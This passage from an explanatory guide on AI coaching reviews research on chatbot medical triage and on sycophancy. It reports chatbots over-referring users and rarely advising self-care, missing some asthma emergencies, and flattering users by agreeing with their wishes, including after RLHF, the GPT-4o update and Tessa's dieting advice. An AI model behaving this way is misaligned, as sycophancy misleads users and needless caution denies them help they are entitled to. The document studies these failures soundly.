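| Gets −0.4 again in the same way, or has no idea what to check | Hints: "Try x = 1 in −2(x − 3), then in your expanded version. Do they match?" |
| Gets 4 and −8, but cannot see why they differ | Shows the step in a similar problem: 7 − 4(y − 2) = 7 − 4y + 8 |
| Says that −4 × −2 is −8 | Leaves the equation and practises multiplying negative numbers |

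The tutor should wait only while the student is trying something new. Two or three minutes is probably enough here, although that is a judgement rather than a research finding. Rearranging an equation is a procedure, and Kapur and Roll give manipulating algebraic variables as an example of a skill for which productive failure has no advantage.

The hint about x = 1 lets the student discover that the expansion is wrong without being told where. If that is not enough, the tutor shows the step in a different problem, so the student still has to apply it to their own. Correcting the sign gives 11 − 2x = 3x + 1, so x = 2.

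If the student thinks that two negative numbers multiply to make a negative, another equation will only give them more practice at the mistake. The tutor can use a pattern instead: 2 × −2 is −4, 1 × −2 is −2 and 0 × −2 is 0, so −1 × −2 should be 2. After a few minutes on this, the student can return to the original equation.

Solving an equation once with help is weak evidence of learning. The next day, the tutor should give the student a similar equation mixed in with several other types of problem, with no hints at first. If the student still cannot solve three in a row after ten problems over several days, the tutor should try a different explanation or suggest showing the work to a teacher.

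The student in the opening section has spent forty minutes on a proof. A long struggle was reasonable because writing a proof requires understanding as well as procedure, and Kapur's students also worked for forty minutes before their teacher explained the solution. If the student's two pages contain several different ideas, the student is probably ready for an explanation of why each one failed and what step is missing. If they repeat the same idea five times, the tutor should have given a hint half an hour earlier.

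## Advice to see a professional, given too often and too late

When a user reports a worrying symptom, an AI coach can advise them to see a doctor. Deciding whether to do so is a form of *triage*, which means judging how soon a person needs care and from whom. *Over-triage* means recommending more urgent care than a case needs, and *under-triage* means recommending care that isn't urgent enough.

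The same AI coach can easily send some users to a professional unnecessarily and others too late. Suppose it answers every message about calf pain with "see a doctor in the next day or two." This is over-triage for a runner whose calves are both sore after yesterday's hills, and under-triage for a runner with one swollen calf who is short of breath and needs an ambulance.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

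*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports that the health product OpenAI launched in January 2026 advised seeing a professional both too often and too late. The researchers used 30 cases written by clinicians. Each case had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They ran each version 16 times, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and gender, whether a sentence played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

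Half of the responses concerned clear cases, for which physicians had agreed on one right answer:

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

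The most widely noted result was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. That was 33 of 64 responses about only two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of those cases to the emergency department. Across all six conditions it under-triaged 17%, so it is misleading to say it misses half of all emergencies.

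The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, and using an inhaler four times had brought only partial relief. In the version with measurements, oxygen was low and carbon dioxide was building up, a sign that breathing may soon fail. One reply included the statement "this is unstable and needs prompt treatment", but still gave 24–48 hours as the time frame for seeking care. Several replies mentioned that the patient could speak in full sentences.

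ChatGPT Health also recommended more urgent care than necessary in 64.8% of cases that people could safely monitor at home. The errors included 31 of 32 responses about a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding and 19 of 32 about harmless blood in the urine after exercise. Some of these errors are debatable, since many doctors would want to see such patients at least once. A coach would also need to rule out muscle breakdown as the cause of red or brown urine after exercise.

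Playing down the symptoms changed the advice in borderline cases, where physicians had accepted either of two neighbouring answers, but made no significant difference in clear urgent cases. This is a narrower effect than some summaries suggest. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift towards less urgent care. The recommendation changed in 13% of responses when the message played down the symptoms and 3% when it did not. Only three of the 480 responses to borderline cases were less urgent than the physicians allowed. The effect could still matter to a coach, because people who want to finish a race or a training plan have a reason to play down what they feel.

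The product's crisis message for suicidal users was also unreliable. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses across seven scenarios. In one scenario, it always appeared when the user described only symptoms and never when the user added laboratory results to the same description.

### Did the answer format cause the errors?

Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, and to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question. One of the journal's reviewers objected that patients do not write this way. The team replied in the published review file that complete, well-organised cases probably made the task easier than it would be in real use. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

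A group at Macquarie University in Sydney tested the objection. In a first version of their reply, from March 2026, they argued that the format caused the failures. They wrote their own asthma case and gave it to each of five models 25 times as a multiple-choice question and 25 times with freely written answers. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

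The group then repeated the experiment with the original study's own 60 case descriptions and six models, and the result was quite different. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, report these figures:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all cases | Under-triage, four emergency descriptions |
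|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84% | 21% |

This time free-text answers looked worse than letter answers, and the group withdrew its general claim that natural conversation fixes poor triage. The four-point scale may explain part of the difference, because it has no option for "today". For suspected ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The two language models that graded the answers often recorded this as "within 24–48 hours", even though a patient who followed the advice might be in hospital within an hour.

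The reply does not show that the models recognize emergencies reliably, though. When the message included the asthma patient's measurements, all 12 letter answers were for the emergency department, but only 7 or 8 of the 12 free-text answers were, depending on the grader. When the message gave only symptoms, no format produced the emergency answer more than a third of the time. The physician who reviewed the answers doubted that this asthma case was an emergency at all, but was also one of the researchers and looked at only 24 answers. The group also could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. Some models do seem to recommend emergency care inconsistently when an emergency develops gradually, but the studies do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

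### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer missed emergencies. Each chatbot received 112 cases, a quarter of them emergencies. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. Each case was a single message, typically about 560 words long, that contained every fact needed for the decision.

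The chatbots gave advice that was not urgent enough in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%; 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending an assessment within 24–48 hours. In 763 of the 786 errors across the whole test (97.1%), the advice was too urgent. The chatbots made this error in about 61% of non-emergency trials.

In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often identified severe deterioration but justified waiting on the grounds that there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health similarly cited the patient's ability to speak. In both studies, the absence of one classic sign seems to have outweighed the signs that were present.

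Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, rating cases as more urgent than they were. But all the chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency, and differed mainly in where they drew the line between one level and the next. The researchers adjusted those lines for each chatbot using one set of messages, then applied them to a second set about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots recognised as many emergencies as before. Some over-triage may therefore be avoidable without loss of safety, although an adjustment would have to work on new cases before anyone relied on it.

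When 50 clinicians rated the cases, any two chose the same level only 63% of the time. They disagreed most about the intermediate levels, where the chatbots also did worst.

### Chatbots that never say "stay at home"

Many people who ask about a symptom do not need a doctor. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) used 45 symptom descriptions that people had posted online, chosen to reflect the usual mix of such questions. Two physicians judged that 2 people needed emergency care, 30 needed a less urgent appointment and 13 could look after themselves. The researchers gave each case to 22 OpenAI models ten times.

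Nine of the models never recommended self-care in any of the 13 cases where it was the right advice. The best at this, o4-mini-high, did so 48% of the time, but it also advised self-care in 14% of trials where the person needed a doctor. The highest overall accuracy was 74%, for o1-mini. A program that told everyone to make a non-urgent appointment would have scored 67% and missed both emergencies.

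*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested different instructions on ten models. With a plain request, the models recognised 13% of the self-care cases. This rose to 30% when the researchers asked them to recall similar cases, consider the usual decision, and imagine whether it would work here. GPT-4.1 went from 0% to 44%, which suggests that it could recognise minor problems but its default answers did not reflect this.

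GPT-5.2 stayed close to zero under the same instructions. The reasoning version of its predecessor, GPT-5.1, had reached 36%, so a newer model can be more cautious than the one it replaces. Because the set included only two emergencies, neither study can show that instructions encouraging self-care are safe.

People do not judge these cases especially well by themselves. A 2025 review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reported accuracy of 47–62% for laypeople and 58–76% for language models. But Kopka and colleagues point out that laypeople generally recognise emergencies and struggle to tell when they can stay at home, which is the decision these models help with least.

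### Recommending care before asking questions

A message such as "My calf hurts, what should I do?" does not contain enough information to choose between rest, an appointment and an ambulance. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests whether models notice such gaps. It reveals a patient's story in up to three stages, and the model has to respond to the information given so far. In 74 of the 269 stages in the final test, the right response was to ask a question before making any recommendation.

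Across 11 models, only 19.0% of responses to those 74 stages mainly asked for information. The figure rose to 33.5% when the researchers told the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The most common mistake was recommending a non-urgent appointment straight away. This may end the conversation before the person mentions that the calf is swollen, or that both calves hurt after a first session on hills.

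Even when a model does ask questions, the user may miss them. ChatGPT answered "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" with advice to sit down and drink water, a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, a list of possible causes, and finally its questions. Each part was reasonable, but a dizzy person may not read that far.

CARE-Bench probably underestimates how often models ask questions. GPT-5.5 had to assign a single action to each response, even one that combined advice with questions. CARE-Bench also limited responses to about 225 words. This limit may have affected 14% of the responses written without instructions, and questions at the end would have been lost first. Of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 37% contained at least one direct question.

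### Why the results differ

| Test | What the models received | Most urgent cases under-triaged | Needless or premature escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | A complete, structured case | 52% for two conditions, 0% for four others | 65% of home-care cases |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | A complete message | 5.5% | 61% of non-emergencies |
| Kopka and colleagues | A real online post | 0–15%, from two cases | 52–100% of self-care cases, depending on the model |
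| Hua and colleagues, with brief instructions | A story told in stages | 10–57%, depending on the model | 15–68% of cases that called for self-care or a question |

The tests gave fairly consistent results for minor problems, which most models escalate too often. Results for emergencies differ mainly because the tests used different ones. A stroke with a drooping face is easy to recognise from text, but the danger of a slowly worsening asthma attack depends on how it will progress. Complete information also makes emergencies easier to recognise, and the psychiatric messages contained far more of it than most people would type.

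The answer format affects the results of some tests but not others. When Weilnhammer and colleagues had the chatbots give a one-sentence recommendation instead of choosing from four triage levels, the chatbots still recognised 96% of emergencies and still overestimated urgency far more often than they underestimated it.

Models also differ too much to be summarized by one figure. In CARE-Bench, with the brief instructions, GPT-5.5 missed only 10% of urgent cases but recommended professional care in 57% of cases that did not yet call for it. Gemini Pro recommended care too early in only 15% of cases, but failed to recommend it in 64% of the cases that needed it. GPT-5.5 is the newest OpenAI model in any of these tests, and the change between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 shows that results for one version may not apply to the next.

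None of these tests involved a patient deciding what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study in which 1,298 people in Britain read a medical scenario and chose a course of action. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The models chose correctly 56% of the time when given the full scenario directly. People using those models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people without them.

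The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out important facts. Two other people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than real people, so they are not an adequate substitute in a safety test. All three chatbots are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but their users can still leave out facts or ignore the answer.

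In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Ranji concludes from this study and the ChatGPT Health test that patients should not use public chatbots for triage at present. That advice would help patients who called a nurse or doctor instead, but those who turned to a search engine would probably choose no better than with a chatbot, judging by the comparison group in the British study.

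Specialised tools may do better. In a study by Cotte and colleagues, summarised by Cheng (2026) on the website 2 Minute Medicine, patients were less uncertain after using an AI symptom-assessment platform and made more appropriate use of care. This is encouraging for purpose-built systems, but it does not show that a general chatbot would have the same effect.

### Why models refer people so readily

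Several of these researchers suspect that safety training makes chatbots too cautious. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that it may push chatbots towards urgency, but they also mention another possible cause, training text full of stories about people whose mental health got worse. Kopka and Feufel suggest that built-in safety measures discourage self-care advice. Both explanations are plausible, and the jump in caution from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 fits a change in training, but nobody outside the company can check what changed. It is equally uncertain why models inserted crisis lines into therapy exercises.

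Liability gives companies another reason for caution. Guo and colleagues argue that over-cautious health answers partly protect the developer while leaving the user worse off. They offer no direct evidence, but the incentive is obvious, since an unnecessary appointment almost never leads to a lawsuit.

The evidence that missing information matters is stronger. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of the home-care cases when it had only symptoms and history, but 34% when it also had measurements and examination findings, because normal results gave it a reason to recommend staying at home. But more data did not always help. It sent every ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department on symptoms alone, yet under-triaged 5 of 16 when it also had blood tests. Some of those replies described the patient's potassium or kidney function as reassuring.

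### When a referral is worth its cost

An unnecessary appointment costs money, takes time, and may use a slot that someone else needs. If a popular chatbot makes many such referrals, it could add to crowding in emergency departments. If the runner from the opening section stops exercising during a three-week wait for a doctor, the tendon loses strength. Patients may get unnecessary tests, and people with health anxiety may become more worried and start looking for the next symptom.

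Users may also start to ignore frequent warnings. Hua and colleagues cite research in which clinicians override a large share of the medication alerts in hospital software because so many are unimportant. Nobody has shown the same effect in people who use AI coaches, but it seems likely. A runner who has heard "consult a doctor" after every sore muscle has little reason to take it more seriously when the symptom is chest pressure.

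Still, caution is often reasonable for a coach that cannot examine anyone. If the only choices are to refer or not, referral makes sense when

*chance of a serious problem > cost of a needless visit ÷ (cost of a needless visit + harm of missing the problem)*

If missing a blood clot is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, the coach should refer anyone whose chance of a clot is above about 0.5%. If a vague message about calf pain leaves a 2% chance, "get this checked today" is therefore good advice, even though 49 out of 50 people who receive it won't have a clot.

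Asking a question can change that calculation. If the runner says that both calves are equally sore, neither is swollen, and they ran hills yesterday for the first time in months, the chance might fall to 0.1%, and the coach can suggest an easy day instead. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model that refers people without asking will send many to a doctor unnecessarily. Questions can't resolve every doubt, though. A runner with deep groin pain needs an examination, because no answer they give can rule out a stress fracture at the top of the thigh bone.

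### What a useful referral contains

Suppose the runner's tendon has been worse each morning for three weeks, despite shorter runs. A coach could write, "If the pain persists, consider consulting a healthcare professional." The pain has already persisted, and the runner still doesn't know whom to see, how soon, or whether to do tonight's heel raises.

A better reply would be: "Your tendon is still getting worse even though you've cut back, and I can't tell why from here. I suggest seeing your physiotherapist this week. Until then, I'd skip running and do the heel raises only if the tendon settles by the next morning. If you feel a snap or can't rise onto your toes, you need to see a doctor the same day."

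Given the reason, the runner knows the advice is not a routine disclaimer and has something specific to report to the physiotherapist. The interim instructions keep the runner from either resting completely or running for another week on a worsening tendon. The deadline also has to be concrete. ChatGPT Health told the asthma patient to get "prompt" treatment, which could mean within an hour or within two days.

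Users also have to be able to follow a referral. In the ChatGPT Health test, the recommended urgency barely changed when patients mentioned an obstacle to getting care. That was correct, because being unable to get an appointment does not make asthma milder, but such patients also need help with the obstacle. If the runner's physiotherapist has no appointments for a month, the coach could suggest asking for a phone call or a cancelled slot, and help the runner write a short message that includes the three weeks of morning scores.

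## Sycophancy and harmful encouragement

Sycophancy in an AI coach can cause harmful encouragement or over-caution, depending on what the user hopes to hear. For example, a runner who has looked forward to a long run all week may not welcome advice to get an injury examined first, so a sycophantic coach may leave that advice out.

Suppose a runner has had a new pain in one spot on the shin for five days. The spot hurts when pressed, and the pain builds to 3 out of 10 during each run. The runner plans to run 16 km tomorrow.

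| How the runner ends the message | What a sycophantic coach might reply |
|---|---|
| "I really want to do it. It's fine at a 3, right?" | "A 3 is well within the acceptable range. Enjoy the run!" |
| "I'd rather skip it. That's fine, right?" | "Of course. One rest day won't cost you any fitness." |

The facts suggest a bone stress injury, so the right advice in both cases is to stop running and get the shin examined. The first reply is harmful encouragement. The second keeps the runner at home tomorrow, but it treats the day as ordinary rest, so they may run the 16 km on Sunday instead.

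Suppose a runner has heel raises to do tonight and feels a familiar ache in the Achilles tendon that settles by every morning. If the runner wants to do the exercises, the coach would be right to agree. The runner is free to skip them, but the coach would be overcautious to say that the tendon needs the rest.

A coach can agree with a user without being sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user reveals a belief or wish, the reply moves towards it, and the reply becomes less accurate, balanced or complete as a result. If a runner has kept up their exercises, "Well done for keeping up your exercises" does not meet the third condition, so a coach can say it freely.

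### How training can reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training increases a model's agreement with a user's false belief. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind that uses a reward model.) In an idealised form, training changes the probability of each reply like this:

*new probability ∝ old probability × e^(pressure × reward)*

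"Pressure" is how strongly the training favours high rewards over staying close to the original model. Suppose the model is equally likely to tell the first runner "enjoy the run" or "get that shin examined", and the reward model scores the agreeable reply 1.0 and the other 0.5. A pressure of 2 multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 2.7, which raises the probability from 50% to 73%. A pressure of 4 raises it to 88%. But if the model had originally agreed only 2% of the time, a pressure of 2 would raise that to 5%. This kind of training changes the probability most when the two replies start out about equally likely, which will often be the case when a coach has only a few typed sentences about the runner.

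Even careful raters can cause this. One rater, comparing replies to the keen runner, may find "enjoy the run" friendlier, while another, comparing replies to the reluctant runner, may prefer "of course". Neither sees the other runner's message. A reward model trained on both sets of ratings can learn to score agreement highly, whatever the user wants to do.

Shapira and colleagues found in computer experiments that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. Their theory explains how training can amplify a tendency that may come from somewhere else. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. Developers usually train a model to imitate example conversations before preference training. After this imitation stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least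 92% of what they would be after preference training. On a test of social advice, scores rose from 41–53% to 75–84% during the imitation stage, and preference training then changed them by no more than 4 points. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

These results weaken the common claim that human raters are the main cause of sycophancy. They do not rule out that human ratings amplify sycophancy in commercial chatbots, because the three models learned largely from preferences that other AI models had generated or judged. A company that trains on its own users' approval may get a different result. Either way, a developer who wants a less sycophantic coach should check the example conversations as well as the ratings.

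### Testing a coach with paired messages

The two shin messages can test for sycophancy because they give the same facts and differ only in what the runner wants. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) builds a score on this idea. It argues that calling a model sycophantic is a causal claim, meaning that the model would have answered differently if the user had leaned the other way. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between two rates, here how often the coach approves the run when the runner wants it and how often it approves when the runner doesn't. If a coach approves in 18 of 20 tries for the keen runner and 6 of 20 for the reluctant one, the ratio is 3 and the score is about 0.5. A score of zero means the runner's preference makes no difference, and a negative score means the coach tends to contradict the runner.

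A score of zero is not enough, because a coach that told everyone to stop would also get it. A better test uses two pairs, one in which continuing is safe and one in which it is not:

| Coach | Safe, wants to stop | Safe, wants to continue | Unsafe, wants to stop | Unsafe, wants to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Continue | Continue | Stop | Stop |
| Sycophantic | Stop | Continue | Stop | Continue |
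| Over-cautious | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Always pushing | Continue | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Contrary | Continue | Stop | Continue | Stop |

Each of the four faulty coaches gets exactly half the answers right, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. The over-cautious and contrary coaches would pass a safety test that used only the last column, in which an injured user wants to carry on.

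The messages in a pair must differ only in what the user wants to do. If the reluctant runner added "I'm exhausted", that would be a new symptom that a good coach should consider. The test should also score only what the coach says about the injury, not the runner's choice, because people are free to skip a session without a reason.

Existing tests of this kind show that framing affects other kinds of advice. *SyPS* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether they were wrong to want payment for emotional labour. The model said yes when the user asked neutrally but no when they sought validation. In the ChatGPT Health study, playing down symptoms also shifted the advice in borderline cases.

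### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reported that 11 leading models, from a generation that included GPT-4o, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers used three sets of messages: general requests for advice, posts by people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, and statements about harmful or dishonest acts. The models approved of the user's behaviour in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful ones. The 49% figure seems to be an average gap in percentage points rather than a ratio, because the Reddit community's approval rate in those cases was zero by definition.

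Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested the effects of sycophancy. The 2025 preprint covered two of them, with 1,604 people. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. After eight rounds of chat, those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right.

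They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. This gives a company that trains on user satisfaction a reason to keep the behaviour. A warm, human-like style did not significantly affect how much the reply changed people's judgment, so making a coach sound more formal would probably not protect its users.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They also measured people's intentions just after the chat and did not check whether they later apologized.

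Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed people for longer and did include a neutral chatbot. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI conversations. Topics included everyday habits and relationships. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was small, and the sycophantic group spent no less time with other people. The gap between their willingness to seek advice from the AI and from friends or family had also narrowed.

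Another of their measures, intention to act on the AI's advice, may matter more for coaching. People who used the sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions, though they were no more certain of their own views than the neutral group. If the same is true of exercise, users will be most likely to follow a coach that tells them what they want to hear.

In a separate test with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users blamed the other person no more after a single conversation with a sycophantic AI than after one with a neutral AI. This suggests that agreement has a smaller effect when the alternative is neutral. It does not contradict the *Science* experiments, because blame is a different outcome from willingness to apologise.

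### When a sycophantic adviser still helps

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that a sycophantic AI moved people away from the way they were leaning, although most experts expect it to push them further that way. About 1,500 Americans each considered ten decisions from a set of 30 and said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone or after chatting for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

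The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the original gap. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would widen the gap. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

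This is probably because a biased adviser can still tell people things they didn't know. Choices moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts and more opposing arguments. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the considerations supported the user. The benefit disappeared, although people still did not become more extreme than those who decided alone. Users also found this version slightly less useful. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 54.6% of 500 people chose a sycophantic AI over neutral and challenging ones, so people seem to like some agreement without always wanting more.

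Some of the tasks resemble coaching decisions. Participants chose how many tedious counting exercises to do for 25 cents each, divided training hours between two imaginary horses, and decided when to stop searching for a better catch in a fishing game. A runner planning the week's training or a student dividing revision time between two subjects is in a similar position. Both are calm and can describe the whole problem, and some facts or a counterargument may improve their plans.

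The resemblance is much weaker for someone who is in pain, halfway through an exposure exercise or afraid of losing their place in a team. The participants had passed comprehension questions, and a standard opening message gave the chatbot the relevant details. A bad choice cost them at most a few dollars. Accuracy could also improve slightly on average even if the chatbot occasionally gave a disastrous answer, and in coaching one such answer may matter more than many slightly better plans. Moving towards the middle is not always an improvement either, because if a runner who has felt a snap behind the ankle wants to stop, any shift towards carrying on is harmful.

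In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested what happens when users depend on an AI for evidence. They asked 557 people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three are even. A chatbot supplied further examples. Someone who guesses "each number goes up by two" can't tell from 8, 10, 12 that they are wrong, because it fits both their guess and the real rule. Only 5.9% of people using GPT-5.1 with its default behaviour found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples.

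A runner who believes that new shoes are causing their shin pain could have the same problem. If the coach explains why new shoes can hurt shins, the runner becomes more confident without learning anything about the bone. It would be more useful to ask whether the shins also hurt in the old shoes. In the experiment, only 14.1% of participants found the rule when the chatbot chose examples that contradicted their guess, so deliberate contradiction was not the best remedy.

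### Bad replies and proven harm

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a study of models in simulated emergency consultations, cites the update as an example of a model validating implausible claims. The BBC reported that one user said ChatGPT had praised them for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

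OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The episode is strong evidence that training on approval can make a commercial model worse, but weak evidence of injury, because nobody has established how many people acted on the replies during those few days. Lawsuits allege grave harm from GPT-4o over longer periods, but those claims are separate and have to be proved in court.

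An older case is Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered to people at risk of eating disorders. Its original version followed a script written by researchers. In 2022, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues reported a trial of 700 women at high risk, in which concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more among women given Tessa than among those on a waiting list.

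In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, published replies in which Tessa recommended losing one to two pounds a week, cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day and weighing herself regularly. The charity took the chatbot down. Cass, the company that ran it, had added a generative AI feature, so the version that gave this advice was not the one researchers had tested.

Tessa's advice was much like what a general weight-loss leaflet might contain, but it was dangerous because people with eating disorders were likely to read it. A person with anorexia who followed it could become seriously ill. The screenshots prove that Tessa gave bad advice, but there is no public evidence that it injured anyone. The advice was not necessarily sycophantic, since a model can give harmful encouragement simply by ignoring the user's circumstances.

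General chatbots have made similar mistakes more recently. In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT gave one persona, a girl who disliked her body, an extreme fasting plan and a list of appetite-suppressing drugs. The group classed 53% of 1,200 replies across several topics as harmful. It chose prompts to elicit dangerous answers, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary teenagers receive them.

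### When the user cannot tolerate rest

Compulsive exercise, which is common in eating disorders, reverses the usual coaching problem because the person finds relief in training and is afraid to rest. They may train through injury or illness, feel guilty or anxious after a missed session, or exercise to make up for eating. In exposure therapy terms, a run relieves their anxiety the way washing does for someone afraid of contamination who has touched a door handle, so the productive discomfort is taking a rest day.

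An AI coach that sees only the training log could easily misread compulsive exercise, because forty days of running without a break look like commitment and a request for a tougher plan looks like motivation. Praising the streak would then reward the compulsion. MoveBench fails a reply that tells a user to run through worsening joint pain, but someone who exercises compulsively may report no pain. Much less evidence has been published on how AI coaches handle compulsive exercise than on how chatbots handle dieting.

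Asking "How would you feel about taking tomorrow off?" may reveal more than another question about effort. If the user replies that they couldn't eat dinner without having run, the coach should stop adding training, avoid calorie and weight targets, and encourage them to see a doctor or an eating-disorder service. Fainting, a very slow pulse or chest pain makes this urgent. A person who has eaten almost nothing for more than about five days also needs medical care before returning to normal meals, because sudden refeeding can dangerously disturb the salts in the blood. Telling them to "just eat something" can therefore be poor advice if it replaces that care.

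### Reducing sycophancy without making a coach contrary

The best-measured remedy for sycophancy was developed for advice about personal conflicts. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model list the people a conflict affects, write several replies and judge which replies each person would find unacceptable. They then trained the model to prefer replies that none of those people would reject.

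| Measure | Before | After | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a plan to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Sided with users whom readers had judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Cleared both sides when each told the same story | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Gap from the human approval rate on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 points |

These are large improvements, though the model still cleared both sides in about a quarter of conflicts. The method doesn't carry over directly to coaching, because a runner's sore shin usually doesn't involve a conflict with another person. A developer could try asking whether the runner's physiotherapist, or the runner six weeks from now, would object to the reply, but nobody has shown that this works.

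Simpler measures are less effective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions to the model only partly reduced social sycophancy. Labels warning users about sycophancy changed how they saw the system but did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

Reducing sycophancy can also make a model less likely to agree with facts. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3-8B, a small, older model, to make it agree less. Before the change, the model agreed 93% of the time on topics where it accepted both of two opposite opinions, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. The adjustment cut this agreement by 89%, but it also made the model about 14% less likely to agree with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round. A test that used only false statements would have missed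 this side effect.

A coach corrected for sycophancy might argue with a runner who correctly says that mild tendon pain is acceptable. It might also become too reluctant to change its advice. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that deferred more to users also deferred more to sources described as reliable. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that several methods of making models resist unsupported pressure also made them worse at revising an answer when the user offered real evidence.

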